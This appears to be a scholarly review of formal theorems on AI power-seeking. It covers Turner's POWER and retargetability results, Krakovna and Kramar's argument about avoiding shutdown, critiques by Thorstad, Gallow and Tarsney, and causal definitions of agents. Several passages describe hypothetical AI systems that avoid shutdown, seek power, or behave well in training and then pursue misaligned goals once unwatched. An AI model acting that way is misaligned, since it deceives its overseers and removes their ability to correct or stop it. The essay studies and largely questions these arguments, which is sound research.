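If *n* rearrangements do this and never produce the same setting twice, then at least *n* times as many permutations of any setting favour B as favour A. At the fork, *n* is 2 because the cellar can swap rewards with the study or with the library. Turner and colleagues had conjectured that larger sets of options would have this proportionally larger advantage, and Turner and Tadepalli proved it.

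The table gives the chance of going right under six rules. Rewards of 3, 2 and 1 can be assigned to the three rooms in six ways, and each column covers two of them.

| How the robot chooses a room | Cellar has 3 | Cellar has 2 | Cellar has 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best room | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The worst room | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Each room with probability proportional to e^reward | 0.33 | 0.76 | 0.91 |
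| At random among rooms with at least 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| At random among all rooms | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Always the cellar | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the last rule fails the definition. Under each of the others, at least twice as many assignments favour right as favour left. The proof covers every rule that depends only on the expected utilities of the available outcomes, including rules that pick the best of a few random options or pick at random from the top tenth. It therefore also covers an AI system that settles for "good enough".

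An agent following these rules chooses where to end up, and choosing a random destination is very different from moving at random. A Pac-Man player who heads for a randomly chosen final screen will usually have to survive the first level, while one who presses random buttons will soon be caught by a ghost.

It also matters whether rewards are assigned to moves or to outcomes. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, the player starts on a platform and has five possible first moves. Suppose four are fatal and only climbing down the ladder is safe. If a rule picks the move with the highest reward, the player dies under four-fifths of the permutations of the rewards. If it picks the final screen with the highest reward, the player stays alive under most permutations, because far more screens lie beyond the ladder. As with goals about whole histories, the conclusion about survival depends on assuming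 goals about outcomes.

Turner has likened retargetability to the property of the same name in Flint's forum post, where a microscopic change gives a system a new target. The formal version is broader. The robot that picks a room at random satisfies it because no setting makes that robot favour the left room, even though changing its settings never changes its behaviour.

For a trained system, θ is the reward function used in training, and the outcome is what the trained policy does. Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with Montezuma's Revenge, a video game that is hard for AI because rewards are rare. DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, never got out of the first room. Changing the rewards in other rooms could not make it go there, so it wasn't retargetable. Go-Explore, a later algorithm that was much better at exploring, was probably retargetable. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that training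 methods become more useful by becoming more retargetable, and that sufficiently advanced methods will therefore tend to produce systems that seek power. In 2022 they thought the only reason AI systems weren't dangerous in this way was that they couldn't yet learn such complicated behaviour.

They also say their results are no cause for concern when the system's goals match human interests, when its decisions are not retargetable, or when those decisions are retargetable only over individual moves.

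### A collection of agents, or one of them

A forum commenter objected that the theorems describe a collection of possible agents, not any one trained agent. Changing the rewards after training does nothing to the finished network, so developers would have to train a second network with the new rewards to get the redirected behaviour. The theorems count across all the networks the developers could have trained, so they show what would happen if one of those networks were drawn at random.

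Another commenter replied that the reward function belongs to the training procedure, so the 2022 paper was never about a single trained agent. Turner and Tadepalli do treat retargetability as a property of the training process and power-seeking as a property of the policy it produces. But the commenter concedes the objection by making this point. If two-thirds of the tickets in a box are red, a ticket drawn blindly is probably red. We can't say the same of a ticket that someone chose by looking, and developers choose rewards deliberately, though not always very carefully.

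Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, come closer to describing an individual agent. They consider a trained agent that has learned some goal, which may not be the one its designers rewarded. Their *training-compatible goal set* contains every reward function for which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. In CoinRun, when the coin is always at the end of the level, the set includes both reaching the coin and reaching the end. They assume that the agent's goal is drawn at random from this set.

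The agent then meets a new situation in which it can shut down or do something else, and from which it can't return to any state it saw in training. The rewards of the new states made no difference during training, so swapping those rewards produces another goal in the set. If the agent can reach *n* states that it can revisit often enough, at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the goals favour avoiding shutdown.

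Suppose there are nine rooms where the agent could stay for good, and the discount rate is 0.9. The agent receives a room's reward at every step, so staying there is worth ten times that reward. It receives the off state's reward only once. Shutting down can be optimal if the off state has a reward of 8 and the best room has 0.5, since staying in that room is worth only 5. Swapping those two rewards makes the room worth 80 and shutting down worth 0.5. There are nine such swaps, one for each room, so staying on is optimal for at least nine goals in ten.

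Krakovna and Kramar list their simplifying assumptions and ask for work on how likely they are to hold. One assumption is that no reward is negative. Suppose the off state had a reward of −1 and every room had −2. Shutting down would then give a total reward of −1, and staying in a room would give −20. If the off state's reward were swapped with a room's, shutting down would give −2 and staying in that room would give −10, so the agent would still shut down.

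The random draw is a much bigger assumption, because training favours some goals over others that fit the data equally well. The proof also lets the reward of each new state vary independently of the rest. A network that has learned to head for the end of a level will probably treat similar scenes alike, which rules out many of the reward swaps the proof relies on. The result improves on the earlier theorems because it counts only goals that training could have produced. But it still describes a collection of goals, and it assumes without proof that a trained agent's goal is a random member of that collection.

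*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), by Richard Ngo and others, reaches a similar conclusion without counting goals. It argues that a system with misaligned goals would behave well in training because it expected supervisors to penalise anything else. Good behaviour would earn reward, which would reinforce the misaligned goals behind it, and the system would seek power more openly once it noticed that training had ended. This argument is about what training does to one system, so the objection about collections doesn't apply. But the argument does need evidence that training produces such goals.

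### Turner's change of mind

Ngo had also criticised Turner's earlier work in a long forum exchange, arguing that it was a mistake to study optimal policies at all. He said that the best possible arrangement of neurons for human reproduction would presumably have us born knowing an enormous amount, but we learn nothing from this about how people behave. Turner answered that a simplified model is a good first step, as when a physicist starts by treating a cow as a sphere. Ngo replied that it was a model of something else entirely, because an optimal policy in a world as complicated as ours would be an impossibly large cheat sheet, which is unlike skill at a task.

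Turner later added a note to the exchange saying that Ngo had been right, that he himself had been very wrong to disagree, and that failing to listen had made his work far less useful. He now considers optimal policies a misleading way to think about alignment.

Turner also came to believe that the 2021 paper had confused rewards with goals. A footnote in the 2022 conference paper explains that rewards shape a network during training but don't ensure that the finished network will try to get them. Two versions of one abstract show the change. The version in Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), says that agents won't be "perfectly optimal", while the version in the conference paper says that trained agents needn't be even approximately optimal for their reward.

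Turner still defends the mathematics. He thinks the theorems are informative about systems that compare plans using a utility function represented inside them, which are close to what Hubinger and colleagues meant by mesa-optimisers. He also thinks the 2022 paper, unlike the first, might apply to realistic training.

Alex Turner's view of the danger has also changed. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024), he wrote that he was worried about people building agents out of AI models and giving them large projects, about competitive pressure to automate economic decisions, about misuse by states, and about power concentrating in opaque automated systems and among their owners. He saw no good evidence that future language models would threaten humanity's survival without anyone giving them a large-scale task.

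### Useful, sought, and sought at any cost

Even a theorem about a single trained agent might not show that it was dangerous. As the philosopher David Thorstad points out in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), people often run together three claims:

1. *Goal Realization*: some things, such as power, would improve an agent's chances of achieving a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations.
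2. *Goal Pursuit*: a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things.
3. *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit*: they are likely to pursue them to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

In his instrumental convergence thesis, Bostrom asserts the first claim and infers the second from it. Thorstad rejects the inference because agents have more than one goal. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The third claim is stronger still. Most people want to be paid, but few would rob a bank and hardly anyone tries to rule the world.

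The theorems support a version of the first claim, in which power means POWER and "a wide range of goals" means most permutations of the rewards. They support the second only in part. For most permutations, an agent that chooses based on outcomes will keep its options open at a proper fork, but predicting that real agents will do the same requires a reason to treat their goals as randomly permuted. The theorems give almost no support to the third claim, because they don't measure how much harm an agent would accept in return for more options.

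Thorstad raised five challenges to such theorems in an earlier working paper, *What power seeking theorems do not show*. In 2026 he raised three against the 2021 version.

His first objection is that avoiding shutdown is the wrong thing to prove, because it explains why people couldn't easily switch off an AI that was already trying to disempower them, but not why an AI would try.

A second challenge is that the danger, as the theorem describes it, would be easy to remove. Designers could replace the single off state with "Dreamland", a large set of connected states that the agent can never leave and in which it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. Suppose there are nine ordinary rooms and 90 Dreamland states, and the agent is patient enough to care only about where it ends up. Dreamland then contains the best state in ten-elevenths of the permutations. A defender can either accept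 that most agents would go there, in which case the problem has an easy solution, or say that a sensible agent would see all the sheep-counting states as much the same.

The second answer is surely right, but it gives up the neutrality that made the theorem attractive. Anyone who treats 90 ways of counting sheep as one outcome has to explain why nine rooms are still nine outcomes, and that explanation depends on a view about what AI systems will care about.

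Thorstad's last challenge is that permutations of an agent's values don't influence what it does. Suppose he values helping an old lady across the road at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but he could not easily have ended up with the swapped values. Adding blackmail and murder to the list makes some crime the best option in 18 of the 24 permutations, up from one of two, but he is no more likely to commit one. This gives the reason behind the forum objection about collections. The number of permutations that favour an act doesn't show how likely a particular upbringing, or training run, is to produce one of them.

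Whether AI training resembles a decent upbringing is an empirical question, and Thorstad's evidence on it is slight. He asked GPT-4o, which he describes as far from the best model, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and its answer was no, on moral grounds. A model's account of what it would do is weak evidence of what it will do when it has tools and a task to finish.

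Some forum writers think the informal case never needed a theorem. A commenter responding to *What is the basis for a belief in power-seeking?* compared the demand for one to doubting gravity before anyone had written down its equations. The commenter observed that people with goals seek money and collaborators because resources help. That is good evidence for the first claim and for a mild form of the second. But it doesn't bear on how far an AI would go in seeking power, and Thorstad uses the same human cases as examples of restraint.

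He grants that AI systems will probably be misaligned to some degree, and he counts even a system that values green tea slightly too highly as misaligned. But the argument for catastrophe needs systems that hardly mind disempowering people, or that value something else enough to outweigh that concern. He thinks the usual examples, such as a program that collects keys and ignores the chests they open, come from systems too simple to show this.

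### Random desires

Gallow (2024), in *Instrumental Divergence*, makes the same distinction between what would be useful to have and what it is rational to pursue. He writes that being a billionaire would help him achieve his aims, but that he won't try to become one because the attempt would take too much time and probably fail. He first posted the paper, then titled *Instrumental Convergence?*, on the forum as a draft for comments.

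He then grants the assumption that Thorstad attacks. He imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, and randomly assigns how much she values each way the world could turn out, with the same average for each. If Sia faces a single choice between two acts with different expected consequences, her desires are exactly as likely to favour one as the other. This result applies to many supposedly convergent means. If all she wants is to bring you milk as soon as possible, stopping to gather resources or improve her own mind would only delay her.

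Gallow does find three biases.

*Sia tends to leave less to chance.* Suppose she can choose one certain outcome or either of two even gambles, each between two other outcomes. A gamble's value is the average of two random values, so extremes partly cancel, and the certain outcome is more likely than either gamble to be the best of the three options. If the values follow a normal distribution, she chooses the certain outcome about 37 per cent of the time and each gamble about 32 per cent. The bias disappears if there is only one gamble, because the certain outcome is also more likely to be the worst option.

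An agent tends to preserve its desires because, if they changed, it would probably stop working towards what it wants now. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025) disputes this, arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goals.

*She tends towards acts that allow more choices later.* This agrees with the count at the fork.

Gallow does not think the third bias is a bias towards power in the ordinary sense, because more options take longer to consider and having more of them than others do can cause resentment. Thorstad adds, citing Gallow, that disempowering humans could itself close off options by leaving fewer agents to deal with. Gallow found no bias towards survival, better technology or more resources as such, and concluded that the three biases he did find give at best weak support to Bostrom's forecast of catastrophe. In *Promotionalism,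 Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Nate Sharadin examines what it means for something to "promote" a goal and doubts that the existing accounts can support a dangerous form of the instrumental convergence thesis.

### Four ways to have more power

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) replies to Gallow and to Thorstad's earlier work. Tarsney agrees with them that nobody had proved the general thesis, but he thinks it contains an important truth. He models an agent's choices as a decision tree that ends in one of finitely many outcomes. A *lottery* assigns a probability to each outcome, and an agent has more power when it can choose from a wider range of lotteries. A *random agent* maximises expected utility, with a utility function drawn from any distribution that treats all outcomes alike, excludes no range of utility functions and almost never makes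 the agent indifferent to everything.

| Position A gives more power than position B if | A random agent choosing between them |
|---|---|
| A offers every lottery that B does, and more | Is likelier to choose A |
| From any lottery in B, A allows a small shift of probability in every direction | Chooses A with probability 1 |
| A offers a relabelled copy of B's lotteries, and more | Is at least as likely to choose A |
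| A contains a relabelled copy of B's lotteries, with room to shift in every direction | Is likelier to choose A |

The result in the second row is the strongest. Suppose B gives each of three prizes a one-third chance, and A lets the agent move up to ten percentage points from any prize to any other. Every agent that isn't indifferent among the prizes prefers A. The objections about collections and upbringing don't apply here, because the result holds for each goal separately and doesn't require drawing goals at random. However, few real choices are like this, and Tarsney accepts that most options close off something that others leave open.

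Gallow had warned that some definitions of power make it trivially true that power is useful. Tarsney answers that his results are elementary but also show that agents may make sacrifices for power. For example, someone who wants only the first prize has a 43 per cent chance of getting it with A and a 33 per cent chance with B. They should choose A even if it carries a risk of up to about 23 per cent of being left with a prize they don't want.

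He also uses the first two rows to defend survival as a common goal. A destroyed agent has only one lottery left, whatever happens without it. A surviving agent could get roughly the same lottery by doing nothing, so survival leaves it at least as many options. This argument avoids the problem of how many states count as being switched off. It is still an idealisation, since an agent that only wants to be off immediately can't get that by staying on.

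Tarsney's negative result limits how far the power theorems apply. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In position A, the agent can rule out one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In position B, it can give one outcome a probability of one-half, leaving the others at one-sixth each.

| What the agent wants | Expected utility of A | Expected utility of B |
|---|---|---|
| Anything except one bad outcome | 1 | 5/6 |
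| Only one good outcome | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Agents that are easy to please choose position A, and agents that are hard to please choose position B. A random agent's likelier choice depends on which kind is more common, and we can't infer that from not knowing its goals. Tarsney proves that no ranking of *all* positions by power can predict a random agent's choices under every distribution of goals. POWER ranks every state, but only after someone has chosen a distribution of rewards.

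The exception is absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome for certain. No agent that maximises expected utility could do better than to have it, and near-absolute power is nearly as good. Tarsney concludes that his results are most informative if future AI systems have a real chance of near-absolute power. They are much less informative if those systems face many rivals, so that seeking power is risky and requires giving up other things they want. The mathematics doesn't predict which of these situations to expect.

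Tarsney doesn't argue that real AI systems will have random goals, so Thorstad's objection about upbringing still applies wherever different goals favor different options. One agent's power, in Tarsney's sense, also doesn't have to reduce anyone else's. If several friends are ordering a pizza and each would accept any topping another suggested, each of them has absolute power over the pizza. Conflict arises when they want different toppings and won't give way, and Tarsney leaves open when seeking power in such conflicts would mean taking it from others.

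## What peer review changed and who used the definitions afterwards

The five main definitions all reached a refereed publication, four of them at conferences. (The large AI conferences referee full papers, much as journals do in other fields.)

| Definition | Researchers | Earlier version | Refereed publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| The four incentives | Everitt and colleagues | Two papers that it replaced | AAAI conference, 2021 |
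| POWER | Turner and colleagues | Preprint, December 2019 | NeurIPS conference, 2021 |
| Retargetability | Turner and Tadepalli | Turner's thesis, 2022 | NeurIPS conference, 2022 |
| Agent | Kenton and colleagues | Preprint, 17 August 2022 | The journal *Artificial Intelligence*, 2023 |
| MEG | MacDermott and colleagues | Workshop paper, 2024 | NeurIPS conference, December 2024 |

### Incentives, agents and goal-directedness

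Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt founded a working group on causal models of incentives in late 2020, according to the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in Oxford. *Agent Incentives* was one of the group's first four papers. It replaced *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* and *The Incentives that Shape Behavior*. By then the researchers had added the instrumental control incentive.

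Two problems with the method remained after peer review. Christiano's actor-critic case from 2019 was still unanswered when *Agent Incentives* came out in 2021, and Kenton and colleagues found the gap in the recommender example only in 2022.

Kenton and colleagues posted their preprint, *Discovering Agents*, on 17 August 2022, and a second version a week later corrected only typos. The preprint's abstract offered an algorithm for discovering agents "from empirical data". By the time the AAAI conference reprinted the abstract as *Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), it included the qualification that the algorithm works "given a set of variables and under certain assumptions".

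They don't explain the extra words. A referee may have asked for them, but Carey had objected under the forum post that someone needs to sort the variables before the method can be used, and the preprint already listed the assumptions behind Theorem 1. The new abstract therefore describes the same result more accurately. Someone who read only the first abstract could have thought the algorithm takes raw data about a system and returns a list of agents.

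The MEG abstract changed less. MacDermott and colleagues called their experiments "preliminary" in the version for an ICML workshop and "small-scale" in the version for NeurIPS, which selected the paper as a "spotlight". "Small-scale" is a fair description, since they used a 40-square grid.

### A theorem becomes a conjecture

The first paper on power changed much more. Turner and colleagues had reached their seventh version by June 2021, and successive abstracts made different claims:

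- An early abstract announced a proof that optimal policies tend to seek power under a wide class of reward distributions.
- A later one offered sufficient conditions for this, under "neutral" reward distributions.
- In June 2021 the claim was that, for most beliefs someone might hold about an agent's reward function, they should expect optimal policies to seek power in certain environments.
- In the accepted paper, most reward functions make it optimal to seek power in those environments.

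The last change replaced a claim about what people should expect with a count of reward functions. Turner and colleagues kept the earlier claim in their discussion, but only for someone with no prior information about the reward. They also conceded in a footnote that some permutations of a reward function may be more likely than others in practice. Thorstad and others later based their main objections on that point.

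In the paper's second version, a numbered theorem supported the claim that farsighted optimal agents will usually acquire resources. By the seventh, the claim had become a conjecture, and it remains one in the accepted text. A forum reader pointed this out while arguing that the paper didn't formalise instrumental convergence in general, and that self-preservation was the only convergent goal it dealt with.

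That reader had spent more than 40 hours on the paper's various versions, and the exchange with Turner over the vase and the one-way street belongs to the same thread. Several differences between the seventh version and the accepted one match points from the thread:

- The sentence about the vase gained the word "immediately".
- The accepted paper explains the principle about forks. Turner had agreed that its absence needed fixing.
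- It warns that irregular randomness can make the main theorem hard to apply, which was the point of the reader's Pac-Man example.
- The result about Pac-Man now covers agents that maximise their average reward. It had previously covered agents whose policy is optimal at every discount rate close enough to 1, and Turner and colleagues now leave the link between the two to future work.

There is good evidence that the reader influenced the first two changes, because Turner conceded both points in writing. For the other two, the only evidence is timing and resemblance, and the conference's referees may have asked for any of the four. The acknowledgements list "our anonymous reviewers" and 29 named people, including Carey, Filan and Hubinger, but not what any of them suggested. Rohin Shah, who had argued on the forums that any behaviour maximises some utility function, was one of the paper's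 five authors. The forum critics and the paper's informal reviewers were largely the same people.

The conference's one visible effect was a checklist that NeurIPS had authors fill in. It asked, among other things, whether they had discussed possible harms from their work. Turner and colleagues pointed to a paragraph where they say the theory could help someone build power-seeking agents that disempower people. They judged that the benefit of understanding the problem outweighs this risk.

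The forum reader also worried about how people would cite the paper, and advised against citing it as a formal proof of a core argument in AI alignment. A prominent critic of AI risk arguments had taken an earlier version to formalise the instrumental convergence thesis. Turner replied that the advice had been good a year earlier, but that he had since hedged his claims more carefully than most researchers do. However, the paper kept its title, which doesn't mention the conditions.

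Turner has said that some of the edits to the 2022 paper on retargetability came from his change of mind about rewards, and he later added disclaimers to the 2021 paper too. The bluntest warning is on the forum version, *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, which now opens with a note dated 16 May 2023. In it, Turner says he expects the post to harm readers' intuitions unless they have first absorbed a later post he wrote about reward.

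### Who took the definitions up

The working group's website, Causal Incentives, listed 20 papers in April 2025, including the two that *Agent Incentives* replaced. Everitt is listed as an author on 18. The other two, one on harm and one on games in which players forget, each share an author with *Discovering Agents* (Jonathan Richens and Matt MacDermott, respectively). The list omits MEG, but it shows that a small group did much of the work.

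*Honesty Is the Best Policy*, a 2023 NeurIPS paper, defines deception using a formal definition of intent and illustrates it with experiments on language models and reinforcement learning. Another paper extends the graphical test for value of information to diagrams with more than one decision. The group also wrote *pycid*, a software package that analyses influence diagrams. It starts from a diagram, so somebody must first decide which variables are decisions and which are utilities.

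The group didn't always reuse its own definition of an agent, though. MEG, for example, does without mechanism variables.

Use outside the group is harder to count. The Alignment Forum listed eight posts that linked to the post in which Kenton and colleagues announced their definition. Of the five it displayed by default, two appear from their titles to be surveys of other people's research, and a third, *Causality: A Brief Introduction*, comes from the group's own series. A link is weak evidence of use, because people also link to work they reject or only mention.

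Later papers show more clearly how outsiders used the definitions. Abel and colleagues, who included Richens, used the 2022 definition in a sceptical argument, and Rajcic and Søgaard did the same with MEG. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* draws on earlier definitions but aims for a measure that is easier to compute. Krakovna and Kramar, Nayebi, and Cifuentes have built more directly on the theorems about power and world models.

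The definitions spread on the forums in large part through the group's own members, who wrote a series of posts that grew out of a conference tutorial in 2023. Other forum writers continued with older questions, as Altair did in 2024 with the question about internal structure.

### Running the algorithm

*Discovering Agents* works through its examples on paper, and the one-line descriptions on the group's list don't mention running the algorithm on an existing system. Ward and colleagues' experiments with GPT-4 and CoinRun come close, but they test for the intentions of a system that someone has already decided to treat as an agent.

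A small actor-critic program would be a natural place to start, but even there a full run would take a lot of work. The program has six object-level variables and a mechanism for each, making twelve variables in all. To find everything that directly influences one of them, an experimenter has to set the other eleven in every combination. Even if each variable had only two values, that would take 2,048 experiments for each, or about 24,600 in total. Two of the twelve are policies, so in about 4,100 of the experiments the actor or the critic would have to train until its behaviour settled.

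Testing one suspected arrow takes much less work than drawing the whole graph. Someone who thinks that the critic responds to how actions affect the state could train it twice, changing only those effects. If the critic's scores differ, the arrow exists. An investigator with a particular worry about a particular system would probably use the definition this way.

### Clarification or use

A forum reader asked how much computation the algorithm needs, fearing that the amount would put people off using the method. Everitt replied in the comments under the post by Kenton and colleagues that whether practical algorithms exist is "almost irrelevant", and that the main value of this work, and of the group's other work on influence diagrams, is "conceptual clarification". He wrote that influence, incentives and agency all rest on the concept of causality, and that the aim is to make clear how they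 are related and what follows.

The actor-critic case supports him. Christiano's diagram looked reasonable, and for three years nobody in the group could explain precisely what was wrong with it. The definition provided that explanation without an experiment.

But Kenton and colleagues claimed more than clarification in the post itself, writing that their definition "enables agents to be identified empirically" and gives extra assurance that a modeller hasn't made a mistake. Someone who runs the algorithm only in their head gets little assurance of that kind, because they have to supply the experimental results from what they already believe about the system. They can discover that their diagram conflicts with their beliefs, but not that the beliefs are wrong. A modeller who didn't know that the recommender's click predictor had learned from people with altered opinions would leave out the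 troublesome arrow and judge the design safe.

Turner defended his theorems in almost the opposite way. When the forum reader asked why it was worth proving things about this particular set of environments, he compared the question to asking someone why they had bought a hammer. He said he knew the tool was useful because he used it regularly and others said it worked for them too. He mentioned SafeLife, a test environment for side effects, as something the theory was starting to explain. The reader asked whether the theorems' conditions held in such environments, or whether optimal policies there just happened to seek power. Turner said the conditions held, though SafeLife required "a bit of squinting".

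Two years later he called the same work practically irrelevant to alignment. The proofs hadn't changed, so his earlier satisfaction with the tool was a poor guide to its value. A definition can be convenient for its inventor because it fits how they already think about a problem.

Everitt's standard has a different weakness. It is hard to fail, because almost any exact definition will seem clarifying to the people who wrote it. A fairer test is whether people who disagreed beforehand can now say more precisely what they disagree about. The definition passes this test for the actor-critic system, where the dispute became a question about which variables are decisions. It does less well with Carey, who co-founded the group and knew the formalism well but still doubted the definition could identify agents.
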